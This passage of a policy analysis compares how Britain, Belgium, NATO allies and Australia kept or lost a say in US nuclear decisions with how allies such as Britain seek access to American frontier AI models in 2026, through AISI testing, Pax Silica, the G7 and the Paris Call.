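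The two leaders also created a Combined Policy Committee in Washington, with three American members, two British and one Canadian, although Canada had not signed the agreement. The committee set the programme of work, allocated scarce materials and settled disputes over what the agreement meant. Its members and their technical advisers could exchange everything they knew. Scientists could exchange research within their own field, but the committee had to approve any arrangements for sharing the design of large plants, which was the most valuable knowledge after the war.

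At a committee meeting in July 1945, Britain consented to the use of the atomic bomb against Japan. It did not want to refuse, so nobody found out whether the United States would have respected a British veto.

### How Britain lost its veto

Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in September 1944 that full military and commercial collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat until both sides ended it. Roosevelt died the following April. In November 1945 President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada signed a short memorandum promising "full and effective cooperation", but the British and Americans soon disagreed about what it meant. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, thought it covered help with building reactors to make plutonium. According to Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, Truman replied that he had meant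 only basic science and that nobody had told him otherwise when he signed.

Canada did not help Britain. Attlee urged Mackenzie King, his Canadian counterpart, to take a strong position on the memorandum, but King declined, according to a State Department note (1946). In April 1946, the Canadian member of the committee also supported the American argument that any new agreement would have to go on the United Nations' public register.

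In August 1946 the McMahon Act, formally the Atomic Energy Act, outlawed most of the sharing that Britain wanted. Congress passed it without knowing about the Quebec Agreement. Robert Lovett, the under secretary of state, all but acknowledged this two years later in draft testimony to the congressional committee on atomic energy. *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)* (Lovett, 1948) refers to the wartime deals as "mysterious under-cover arrangements" and assures members that this time, unlike before, the government had acted with their knowledge. British legislators were no better informed. The government issued the agreement's text as a Command Paper in 1954, according to the treaty record in UK Parliament's *Articles of agreement governing collaboration* (1943).

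Britain still had uranium. Under an interim rule of July 1946, Britain and the United States split new ore equally. Britain had few uses for its half yet, so it accumulated about 3,200 tons while the American programme ran short. This led the United States to resume negotiations in November 1947. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the American Members* (1947) records Lovett's warning that many in Congress wanted to write uranium clauses into the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Europe. Lovett opposed making aid conditional on ore, but he expected Congress to press for it if the talks failed.

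The British negotiators arrived with orders not to ship any of the stockpile, but they went home halfway through the talks and came back ready to agree. The deal of 7 January 1948, called a *modus vivendi* because it was an informal arrangement rather than a treaty, ended the Quebec Agreement and with it the British veto. The United States got all the Congo's uranium for two years and most of Britain's surplus. Britain kept its place on the committee and received information in nine agreed areas, on terms Lovett considered "heavily loaded in our favor".

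The committee was still meeting in July 1948, with the British and Canadian ambassadors attending, according to the State Department's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1948). But its main job was now to allocate ore, which suggests that an ally can keep a seat long after losing the rights that made it valuable.

Secrecy probably explains only part of the loss. If Congress had known of Britain's rights in 1946, it might well have made an exception for sharing information. It seems much less likely that Congress would have accepted a foreign veto over the bomb, a power that even the State Department "especially wanted to get rid of".

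### Britain's return in 1958

A small group of British ministers had decided in January 1947 to build a bomb without American help. Talks on restoring cooperation resumed in 1949 and collapsed the next year. *Atomic Shield*, the US official history by Hewlett and Duncan, lists this episode as "Fuchs and failure", after Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British team at Los Alamos who confessed to spying for the Soviet Union. Donald Maclean, who served in the committee's secretariat in 1948, also turned out to be a Soviet agent.

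Britain tested an atomic bomb in October 1952 and hoped this would impress the Americans. The following month the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, which left Britain years behind again. Cooperation returned only after Britain successfully tested a hydrogen bomb of its own design in November 1957. In 1958 Congress changed the law so that the United States could share weapon designs with an ally that had made "substantial progress" by itself, a condition only Britain met. On 3 July 1958 the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, which Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, called "the Great Prize". It let them exchange nuclear materials, technology and information, but did not restore the veto.

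British expertise was only one of the causes. The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first satellite, a month before the 1957 test, and the launch gave the Americans more reason to pool their work with an ally's. Still, Britain gained nothing in 1952, when it had reproduced what the United States could do in 1945, which suggests that expertise has to be close to the frontier to count.

### Belgium and the Congo's uranium

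During the war the best uranium ore in the world came from the Belgian Congo, a colony whose people had no part in decisions about the ore. In September 1944, *The Belgian Minister for Foreign Affairs (Spaak) to the American Ambassador* (Spaak, 1944) set out a secret agreement between Belgium, the United States and Britain. Belgium would ensure that the two allies received ore containing about 3.44 million pounds (1,560 tonnes) of uranium oxide, and would give them first refusal on all the Congo's uranium for the length of the contract and ten years afterwards.

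The mining company received payment and equipment to reopen the mine. In article 9, the two governments promised Belgium that it could take part "on equitable terms" if they ever used the ore commercially as a source of energy. The article set no date or share and named no committee. But Belgium could not use the ore for energy unless both governments agreed.

The McMahon Act then became an obstacle. In June 1947 Alan Kirk, the US ambassador in Brussels, told the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American programme, that the Belgians wanted reassurance about article 9 above all. Gullion's notes, *Memorandum of a meeting between the Atomic Energy Commission and Ambassador Kirk* (1947), record that Spaak had called the Act's conflict with the "treaty" unfortunate. The commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, seriously objected to sharing because plants for industrial power had much in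 common with plants for making bombs, but he preferred not to raise this with Spaak. Someone suggested sending Belgium radioactive isotopes as a gesture. Kirk also said the Belgians could be counted on to honour the contract, so the commission had little to fear from disappointing them.

Secrecy further weakened Belgium's position. In a memorandum that Kirk (1947) forwarded in *The Ambassador in Belgium (Kirk) to the Secretary of State*, the Belgians complained about frequent questions in parliament and asked whether so much secrecy was necessary, since everybody knew who bought the uranium. In August 1949 the Belgian prime minister told parliament that no secret treaty existed, so his government could hardly call on the public to help enforce the agreement. A month later his foreign minister, Paul van Zeeland, visited the State Department and asked to review the agreement's wording. According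 to Arneson's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Van Zeeland also wondered whether Belgium might have a research reactor, in the Congo if Belgium itself was too exposed, or send scientists to work on American reactors.

By 1951 the argument had turned to money. A Belgian paper in the State Department files claimed that buyers paid $2 to $2.50 more per pound of oxide for ore from Colorado than from the Congo. On 3.44 million pounds, the difference would be $7 million to $9 million. Belgium also asked for help paying for its own atomic programme. The State Department's *Statement of the Position of the United States and the United Kingdom* expressed sympathy for Belgium's interests under the 1944 agreement but reservations about this wider request. The Atomic Energy Commission later considered a settlement that would raise the Congo's revenue from uranium.

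In November 1955, eleven years after Spaak's letter, the British government published an agreement with Belgium on the peaceful uses of atomic energy (Hansard, 1955). Belgium therefore got something for its ore, but it had sold the ore in advance and had to ask for everything else as a favour.

### NATO's Nuclear Planning Group

Britain and France had their own nuclear forces in the 1960s, but the other European members of NATO had no nuclear secrets or rare ore to trade. They did have territory, some of it with American nuclear weapons on it. *The Special Committee* (Hughes, 1966), a paper by the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, attributes their interest in nuclear policy to security and prestige. West Germany had the most at stake, because a nuclear war in Europe would probably devastate it, and it had very little say over when or where one might start.

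The Germans wanted what Hughes called a "hardware solution", in which allies would jointly own some of the weapons. The main proposal was the Multilateral Force, a fleet of missile ships with crews from several countries. The United States would have kept a veto over it. Most allies were unenthusiastic, and France was hostile. Britain feared that giving Germany any control would ruin the chance of a treaty with the Soviet Union against the spread of nuclear weapons.

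On 31 May 1965 Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, proposed that four or five defence ministers meet to discuss nuclear planning. Ten countries wanted to take part. The Americans tried to limit the most sensitive discussions to the United States, Britain, West Germany and Italy, but the Dutch insisted on including a smaller country and wanted that place for themselves. The ministers drew lots for it, and Turkey won the place.

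At the group's first meeting, in February 1966, the allies without nuclear weapons asked for assurances that a nuclear response would come in time if they were attacked, that there would be no premature strikes, especially from their own soil, and that the risk of devastation would be shared equally. The Americans explained how they chose targets. McNamara said he had learned more about his colleagues' views in three hours than in the previous five years. The committee could only make recommendations, yet German demands for nuclear hardware became less insistent as the meetings went on.

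NATO made the arrangement permanent in December 1966 as the Nuclear Planning Group. At first the group had seven members at a time, three of them in seats that rotated every year. According to NATO's *Nuclear Planning Group (NPG)*, rotation ended in 1979 and every ally except France now belongs. A staff group prepares the meetings, the members decide by consensus, and the United States chairs the senior advisory body on policy and planning.

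Allies in the group set nuclear policy and planning by consensus, but the US president decides whether to use an American weapon. NATO's claim that allies "maintain political control of all aspects" of its nuclear deterrent through the group is therefore overstated. The allies' influence on policy is real but hard to measure. At the first meeting under the new name, in April 1967, ministers discussed American strategic forces and found both the forces and the plans for using them adequate, according to NATO (1967). Over the following decades they also agreed on policies for tactical weapons and nuclear demolition charges. Ministers published a communiqué after each of their meetings until June 2007, according to walberque in *NATO's Nuclear Communiqués*, so for forty years outsiders could follow what the group had agreed.

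The Americans had good reason to offer all this, because consultation required them to give up much less than joint ownership would have. The allies had bargaining power partly because the Americans worried about what West Germany would want if it got nothing.

### Pine Gap

Pine Gap, near Alice Springs in central Australia, is a ground station for American intelligence satellites. It opened in the late 1960s to give early warning of Soviet missiles and has since expanded to cover terrorism, weapons programmes and many other subjects.

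Before Pine Gap opened, Australian officials negotiated with the CIA and obtained access to all the intelligence the base would produce. *Australia's participation in the Pine Gap enterprise* (Ball, Robinson and Tanter, 2016) describes how Australians still faced restrictions in the operations room at first, but these were gone by the end of the 1970s. Australians now hold posts such as deputy chief of the facility and help direct satellite operations. Only the American cryptographic room is closed to them.

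Australia hosts foreign capabilities on its territory under the principle of "full knowledge and concurrence", which Pyne (2019), then defence minister, defined for parliament in *Ministerial Statement*. Full knowledge means that Australia understands each capability in detail, and concurrence means that it approves the capability's presence and purpose. The United States must consult Australia about any new purpose, report the results and give notice of significant new equipment. Australia does not approve each task, but it can withdraw its agreement altogether.

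Australia's Labor Party originally wanted far more. In 1963 it demanded joint control over orders sent through another American base, the naval communications station at North West Cape, which could relay an order to fire nuclear missiles. Gough Whitlam, a future prime minister, called for "no annihilation without representation". The Strategist's *The US–Australian joint facilities and the invention of General Knowledge* (2013) credits Bob Hawke, prime minister from 1983, with reducing that demand to approval of a base's general function. The two governments set out the principle for North West Cape in a 2010 exchange of letters, which DFAT's *Exchange of letters relating to Harold E. Holt Naval Communications Station* (2010) describes.

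It is unclear how much influence this gives Australia. Pyne said Australians made up about half the workforce, but Ball and colleagues count only 50 people in operations among the roughly 420 Australians at Pine Gap in June 2008. The rest were 320 contractors' employees and 50 police officers. Ball and colleagues also conclude that most of the satellites' tasks come from the United States and reflect its priorities. Pyne gave no example of Australia refusing a new purpose or withdrawing its agreement. Closing the base would be too drastic to be of much use in a disagreement over one operation.

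Australia also shares responsibility for what the base does. The New Daily's *The spy base we’re not supposed to know about is getting bigger* (2026) reported in October that Pine Gap was expanding and that defence experts thought its intelligence was probably supporting American strikes on Iran. The government refused to answer questions from members of parliament. Australian ministers may know exactly what the base contributed, which is more than most allies would know. But under the rules Pyne described, the ministers would not have had to approve it.

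### Five conditions for a lasting seat

These histories suggest five conditions that might help a seat last: a continuing American need for the ally, a written right that the legislature knows about, a body that meets regularly, the ally's own expertise, and supporters inside the US government. The table gives a rough judgement of how far each case met them.

| | Continuing need | Written right known to Congress | Regular body | Own expertise | Backers in Washington | Result |
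|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1943–48 | Strong, then mostly for ore | No | Yes | Strong | Fewer after Roosevelt | Lost its veto and most exchange |
| Britain from 1958 | Strong | Yes | Yes | Strong | Yes | Lasting exchange, no veto |
| Belgium | Strong at first | No | No | Weak | A sympathetic ambassador | Payment, late civil cooperation |
| NATO allies | Strong | Public, but not a legal right | Yes | Weak at first | McNamara | Lasting consultation, no control |
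| Australia | Strong | Partly; mostly policy and letters | Joint staff work daily | Grew at the base | Intelligence agencies | Lasting knowledge, no say over tasks |

In every arrangement that lasted, the larger power continued to need something from the ally, but that need wasn't enough for Belgium. Need gets an ally into a negotiation, where it has to obtain something that will outlast the need. Australia obtained jobs inside the base, while Belgium accepted a promise.

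Allies did not always need Congress to gain a say. Neither the Nuclear Planning Group nor Australia's place at Pine Gap depended on a new act of Congress giving allies a right to be consulted. Britain and Belgium needed Congress because they wanted information that a statute forbade officials to share. In AI, an administration could probably promise on its own to consult an ally before restricting a model. A promise to exempt the ally from licensing would be much safer if written into law, since a later Commerce Secretary could otherwise reverse it with a letter.

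Expertise seems to affect what an ally gets more than whether it gets a seat. Britain could not have secured the 1958 agreement without its own hydrogen bomb programme. But Turkey got into the planning group by lot, and ministers from countries without nuclear weapons learned the subject by attending. Arriving with no knowledge would still be risky, because the ally would have to take the American account on trust. Belgium took it on trust and badly overestimated how soon atomic power would arrive.

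Backers mattered in every case, but they don't stay in office forever. Roosevelt's promises lost much of their force when he died. McNamara left the Pentagon less than a year after the planning group's first meeting, but the group carried on because it had members, staff and a schedule of meetings. Britain's committee also survived, though with much less to do. A body that meets regularly is therefore perhaps the most valuable of the five, provided it has something to discuss.

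In every lasting arrangement, the ally also accepted less than it wanted. Germany stopped pressing for joint ownership of weapons, Australian Labor gave up its demand for control over individual orders, and Britain did not get its veto back in 1958. An ally that asks for a veto over American AI releases would probably fail, and might do better to ask for notice, reasons and a chance to object.

These four histories don't show which conditions are essential, because several usually occurred together. In all four, the allies had something the United States badly wanted, so a country with less to offer might meet the other four conditions and still get nothing.

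### Where the comparison with AI fails

Roosevelt could give Britain a veto over the bomb's use in 1943 because the government owned it and nobody in the United States could use it without him. Private companies own the AI models, so a president's promise to consult allies would not cover a company that withheld a model on its own initiative, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. A company's promise, in turn, would not cover an order from the Commerce Department. An ally would need a recognised role in both the company's decisions and the government's, whereas NATO's defence ministers had to persuade only one government.

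AI models also change far faster than nuclear forces. The planning group first met 22 months after McNamara proposed it, whereas Anthropic released a successor to Mythos Preview two months after announcing that model in April 2026. A right to discuss one named model would be out of date before a similar group first met, so the right would have to cover every model above some level of capability. Ministers who meet once or twice a year would also be too slow to exercise it. The June order gave Anthropic 90 minutes, and an ally could have responded in that time only if it already had officials in Washington with the right clearances and someone was obliged to call them.

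In one respect, allies are better placed on AI than they were on nuclear policy, because Britain and Belgium were asking for knowledge that could help them build weapons. A country that wants its hospitals to have the same model as American hospitals is asking to buy a product, and the United States can give notice before a ban without revealing how the model works.

A data centre, however, gives its host less bargaining power than ore from the Congo or a site in central Australia. The ore became less important as the United States and Britain found other sources. Pine Gap has kept its value for almost sixty years because a ground station has to be within sight of its satellites and far from anyone who might intercept their signals. An AI company can replace a data centre in two or three years. A host that settles for a single promise when it signs the first lease could end up like Belgium.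 It would do better to approve the site in stages and make each new stage conditional on the consultation having taken place.

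## Where allies are heard on AI today

No ally has a right to be consulted before Washington restricts a frontier model. Allied governments do reach US officials and the AI companies through a British testing institute, technology agreements, summits, a supply-chain coalition and intelligence partnerships. The same questions apply to each channel: who takes part, what the ally contributes, what the participants decide, and whether they have ever changed who gets a model.

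### How AISI won early access

Britain set up AISI in 2023, after the first international AI safety summit. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) compares AISI's work to crash-testing a car. Leading American developers let the institute test their models before release, although no law requires them to.

AISI offers skilled testers and results that outsiders are more likely to believe. Developers have a stake in how their own models score, and the US government keeps many of its assessments classified. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* argues that other governments don't want to depend on either the developers or the US government. AISI is also, according to Bloomberg, the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models.

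Because of this reputation, AISI was the only body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to judge the safety of Mythos Preview in April 2026, when the company decided that the model was too dangerous for general release. The institute published its evaluation within a week. According to CEPA, the evaluation warned that Mythos could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure. The tests did not go that far, since they used a simulated network that nobody was defending.

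Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, said many countries wanted to learn from AISI, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

Early testing lets Britain prepare its defences and gives its officials first-hand knowledge of upcoming models. It also lets AISI report problems to the developer in time for them to be fixed. The developer still decides whether to release the model, and none of these accounts describes a developer delaying a release because AISI objected.

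### The White House request of September 2026

In the second week of September, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not offered AISI its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.1. On 18 September, Dacombe (2026) wrote in *Britain can’t ban its way to AI power* that the institute's access had always been a form of patronage, dependent on the goodwill of the American companies and, officials now suspected, of the US government.

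The officials were right to suspect this. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. President Trump had met Andy Burnham, by then the British prime minister, at the United Nations two days before the Politico report.

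A senior administration official said American systems had to be secure before AI companies shared a model with partners. The US government should go first "because they're American companies", the official said, and this had been the policy for every new frontier model. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* points out that the June executive order sets out the same sequence.

There is a reasonable argument for this: if a model can find holes in the software that runs American power stations, American agencies will want to repair them before anyone else, even an ally, learns about them. But AISI's staff look for dangerous abilities so that developers and defenders can respond, and what they find can protect Americans too. The length of the delay also matters, because if a company released its model as soon as the US review ended, AISI would have no time to test it beforehand.

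Anthropic appears to have complied. Its announcement of Mythos 5.1 said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the government to add domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. AISI was therefore excluded along with other foreign organizations. Its director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. OpenAI declined to comment.

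The request may not have caused the exclusion. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) says that Anthropic limited AISI's access after receiving the request, but the exclusion became public at least eleven days before the request did. Either the White House had asked privately earlier, as the official's remark about a standing policy suggests, or Anthropic had guessed what the government would want.

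### The reversal of 11 October

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had dropped the request and that AISI would again get models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI before release. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed the next day that testing would continue (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

Nobody has publicly established why the White House changed its mind. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. There are three partial explanations.

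The Telegraph credited lobbying by Narayan. He may well deserve the credit, but the British government had good reason to encourage that account after an embarrassing month. Narayan said that Britain had worked closely with the United States, and he praised a recent AI summit hosted by King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together. The third explanation, which has little to do with Britain, is that Trump's administration was becoming more willing to regulate, although he had said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere with American models. On 9 October his new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Reuters read the reversal as part of a softer line on international safety work.

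These explanations are compatible, and all of them fit the timing. The loss of access lasted about a month, counting from the first report about Mythos 5.1. We can't conclude that AISI's expertise forced Washington to back down, because the institute had the same expertise in September. At most, its record gave Narayan an argument to use.

The reversal allows American companies to share their models with Britain without annoying the administration, but it doesn't require them to, so it gave AISI no right of access. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said a country that relies on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Conner pointed out that the unpublished August framework might still forbid such sharing.

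AISI has since tested at least two of OpenAI's strongest models. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), it reported that both had broken into its hardest simulated company network, without help, in every run they completed. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in at a median cost of $168. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

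The institute ran these tests with the models' safeguards off, which an ordinary customer can't do, so OpenAI was evidently cooperating. OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the date doesn't show whether it began cooperating before the release. The results also give no information about Anthropic, the company that had withheld a model.

### The technology prosperity deals

The British and American testers do have a written agreement to cooperate. On 18 September 2025, during Trump's state visit, the two governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a memorandum of understanding on AI, quantum technology and civil nuclear power. Under it, AISI and its counterpart in the US Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, agreed to develop better ways of measuring what models can do and to exchange staff. American companies announced large investments in Britain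 at the same time, including OpenAI's Stargate UK, a data-centre project that is now paused.

The memorandum was not legally binding, and the two governments had tied it to progress on a wider trade agreement. The United States suspended the memorandum in December 2025. Press reports attributed the suspension to American frustration over other parts of the trade talks, including Britain's food standards and its tax on large digital companies, which British officials responsible for AI could do very little about.

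The suspension apparently did not harm AISI's testing. Anthropic gave the institute Mythos Preview four months later, and AISI tested Fable 5 before its release in June. Its access must therefore have come mainly from its relations with the companies, which suggests that the deal itself added little. The deal also did not cover which foreign users could have a model, or warning Britain before a restriction.

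The United States signed similar memoranda with Japan on 28 October 2025 and with South Korea a day later. Like the British one, they cover several technologies and provide for cooperation between the countries' AI safety institutes. They also promote exports of AI technology. Neither Japan nor South Korea gained an exemption from the June order through its memorandum.

Australia has also been negotiating with Washington over technology. An agreement copied from the Japanese or South Korean text would give it regular meetings between officials and a joint research programme. If Australia wants more than that, it should ask for a sentence requiring the Commerce Department to notify Canberra before restricting a model that Australians already use. The United States would give up almost nothing by agreeing, and an Australian ambassador could cite the promise, though it could still lapse in a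 trade dispute.

### Britain's request and the Evian summit

Three days after the June order, Downing Street was lobbying the White House to exempt Britain, according to *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (Ingham, 2026). The Group of Seven (G7) summit opened in Evian, France, the same day, so Keir Starmer, then prime minister, could raise the matter in the same building as Trump and Howard Lutnick, the official who had signed the order.

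*G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) cites three diplomatic sources who described a possible scheme to exempt a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban. Delegates discussed it mainly with Lutnick, around the opening dinner. One source said the partners could be countries or companies.

Britain reportedly wanted a list of approved countries, though the public evidence for this is thin and rests largely on the United States Studies Centre's account. Such a list would have covered every British hospital and software firm at once, much as the diffusion rule did for chip buyers, whereas a list of companies would have left Washington to choose among British applicants one by one. The system that emerged in July and August selects organisations rather than countries.

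Britain's own request for an exemption failed quickly. On 17 June, Stan (2026) reported in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* that Washington's answer was "zero chance".

The leaders ended the summit that day with a joint statement promising closer cooperation on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI, according to B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026), a Danish report based on Reuters. No European bank had access to Mythos at the time. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued that both Europe and the United States gain if European companies can safely use the best models, because the two use each other's technology and have connected financial systems.

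Company executives got at least as good a hearing as most of the governments. At a closed lunch with Trump and other leaders, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led alliance to set rules for AI. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* that Canada supported the idea, but nothing binding came of it.

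It is hard to say whether the Evian summit changed anything. The Commerce Department began to restore access nine days later, and complaints from America's G7 partners may have helped. But Anthropic, its American customers, more than 80 security experts and members of Congress were pressing for the same result, and the first organisations to get Mythos 5 back were American. If the allies had persuaded Lutnick of the case for trusted partners, that first group should have included some foreign organisations.

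The G7 has no formal powers, holds one summit a year, and does not include Australia, Norway or the Netherlands. Its members could talk to Lutnick on the fourth day of the ban only because their meeting was already scheduled.

### Pax Silica

Australia belongs to Pax Silica, the American-led coalition on AI supply chains. The State Department launched it in Washington in December 2025 with a declaration that Japan, South Korea, Australia, Britain, Israel and Singapore also adopted. The Netherlands and the UAE attended without signing, according to Particle.news' *U.S. and Partners Sign Pax Silica to Build Trusted AI Supply Chains*. Members supply inputs that American AI companies need, such as Australian minerals, Korean memory chips and Japanese manufacturing equipment.

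The *Pax Silica Declaration* is mostly about supply chains, but it lists "frontier foundation models" alongside energy, minerals and semiconductors among the technologies on which the signatories encourage joint work. The signatories also say they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of technologies shaping the AI economy.

Quoting that sentence to the Commerce Department would not help an allied diplomat much. "Endeavor" only commits members to try, and the text doesn't define a trusted partner or provide a procedure for a member that loses access. The next part of the declaration supports the other side by calling for cooperation to protect sensitive technologies from "undue access".

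By its second summit, on 25 June 2026, the coalition had grown to include the Netherlands, the UAE, Norway, Germany, India and others. The EU joined that month after France dropped its initial opposition, according to Brookings' study of middle powers. Brookings counts 24 signatories including the EU, while Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. Canada is not a member. Bean reports complaints that the coalition is unfocused, non-binding and centred on the United States, but he thinks highly of its prospects.

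The June summit was an unusually good test of whether membership gives an ally a say over models, because the Commerce Department's order was still in force and citizens of every foreign country represented there could not use Fable 5. Thirty-five countries signed a separate statement on AI that day. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs Pax Silica, said it expressed the view that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction".

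*US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (The National, 2026) reports that Helberg did not answer a question about Anthropic, but said the United States was releasing its most advanced models carefully so that friends and partners would not be attacked. Another State Department representative said that American dominance and the protection of critical technologies were compatible, and that the coalition was "built exactly on that understanding". Neither offered members an exemption or a part in the decision. The next day, Lutnick restored Mythos 5 to organisations in the United States.

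On 15 November ten countries signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). Norway, the Netherlands and the EU, all members by June, did not sign that day.

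The new declaration creates five working groups. According to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), they cover:

- policies to encourage innovation
- the use of AI in strategic industries
- the security of supply chains
- secure hubs for investment and supply
- the resilience of technological infrastructure

None of the five groups has the job of deciding who gets a frontier model. The group on the use of AI comes closest, since a factory or a port can't adopt a model it isn't allowed to use. An ally that wants to raise access should probably start there. The declaration also defines "sensitive technologies" to include software and knowledge whose improper transfer could create economic, military or intelligence risks. A frontier model easily fits that description. Members have therefore agreed to help stop such transfers, but they haven't agreed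 on how Washington should treat members when it decides which transfers are improper.

Like the first declaration, this one is political and creates no legal obligations. Its practical work so far is a shipping scheme, announced by Helberg in June, to speed up the movement of members' AI equipment through Panama. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) puts the scheme's cost at $50 million. The same article mentions a proposed $250 million fund and raises the question of how the participants will finance and supervise both.

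Working groups could still prove to be the most useful thing Pax Silica has produced. NATO's allies learned nuclear policy by attending meetings, and a group with regular members and an agenda can take on new subjects. But such a group would need an American member with influence over export licences. Helberg works for the State Department, while the June order came from Commerce and the September request from the White House.

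### Intelligence partners and AUKUS

The closest allies have older, more private channels to Washington. The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance regularly write security advice together. In April 2024, for example, the NSA and its partners published joint guidance on deploying AI systems securely. Officials who do this work know each other well and could warn one another about a model without leaving a public record.

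There is little public evidence that allies influence access. The June order made no exception for the Five Eyes, and in April Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to Britain but not to Australia. The head of the Australian Signals Directorate has said that her agency has the most advanced models available, but has not said whether it got them through the alliance or an ordinary contract.

The AUKUS defence pact looks more promising because it covers AI and has already changed American export rules. In April 2024 the Commerce Department cited the pact when it dropped many of its licence requirements for exports to Australia and Britain. Two years later Lutnick's letter created a new requirement for Anthropic's models, which applied to Australians and Britons along with everyone else, despite the earlier exemption. An AUKUS clause on frontier AI would have to explicitly cover letters sent to individual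 companies.

Any judgement here is limited because American officials may have consulted their counterparts in London or Canberra about a model without disclosing it. If they did so before 12 June, it did not stop the order, and Britain still had to ask for an exemption three days later.

### Coordination without Washington

Allies can also talk to each other and to the companies without the US government. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to have models tested by outsiders "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (November 2026) that the text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

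Canada is not part of Pax Silica, where it could make its case to many American officials. It did sign the Paris Call, which includes no American officials but does include two of the developers whose models allies most want. OpenAI might therefore alert Ottawa sooner about a serious incident. But either company would still have to obey an order from the Commerce Department, and nothing in the Call would make such an order less likely.

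Britain has tried to use its expertise in testing AI to organise middle powers. In April Kendall named France, Germany and Canada as partners, and promised that Britain would use a July meeting of national AI security institutes to publish its best practice on evaluating models. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (October 2026) argues that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them do so.

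Its case looks stronger after September. The White House could cut off a single institute with a request to two companies, and Britain had to regain access alone. If several governments ran serious tests and published the results together, excluding them would be more awkward for Washington and more damaging to developers that want their models trusted abroad.

Britain has a reason to hesitate, though. Its early access is valuable partly because nobody else has it, and American officials who worry about who sees a new model will worry more if AISI has a dozen partners. Sharing methods would avoid most of this problem. France and Germany could learn how AISI builds its tests without getting access to an unreleased model, which is roughly what Kendall promised. They would then have the expertise but would still need a developer willing to let them test its models.

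In a second Chatham House article, *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) doubts that middle powers can do enough by themselves. Krasodomski wants Britain to use its G20 presidency to seek global safeguards against losing control of powerful AI, and says this needs the support of the United States and China. Because both countries are members, the G20 is a better place than the Paris Call to negotiate safety rules, but China's membership makes it a poor place for an ally to ask for privileged access to American models.

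### Which channels amount to a seat

As far as public evidence shows, no ally has a standing seat in decisions about access to frontier models. AISI comes closest. It has expertise, regular work and supporters among the developers, but it lacks a written right that Congress knows about, which is one of the five conditions that helped nuclear allies keep their place. Pax Silica's working groups may eventually give allies a seat in decisions about supply chains. The G7 and the Paris Call offer allies only attendance, and Washington can suspend cooperation under the prosperity deals.

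| Channel | Who takes part | What allies contribute | What the participants decide | Has it changed an access decision? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's early testing | AISI and American developers | Testing expertise | What to test and what to report | Probably, in October 2026, when AISI regained its own access; the cause is unconfirmed | Regular work, but no right to it |
| Technology prosperity deals | The United States with Britain, Japan and South Korea separately | Research, investment, testing | Joint research and measurement | No known case | Written cooperation; Washington suspended the British deal |
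| G7 summit at Evian | Seven governments, the EU and guests | Diplomatic pressure | A joint statement | Unclear; Washington refused Britain's exemption | Attendance |
| Pax Silica | About 24 members; ten signed in San Francisco | Minerals, chips, energy, capital | Supply-chain projects and protection of technology | No known case | Possible seat on supply chains; attendance on models |
| Five Eyes and AUKUS | Close intelligence and defence allies | Intelligence, bases, military cooperation | Mostly secret | No public case | Standing seats on defence; none visible on AI access |
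| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies, without the US government | Political support for safety commitments | Voluntary testing and incident alerts | No known case | Attendance |

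## What alignment with the United States costs, and the alternatives

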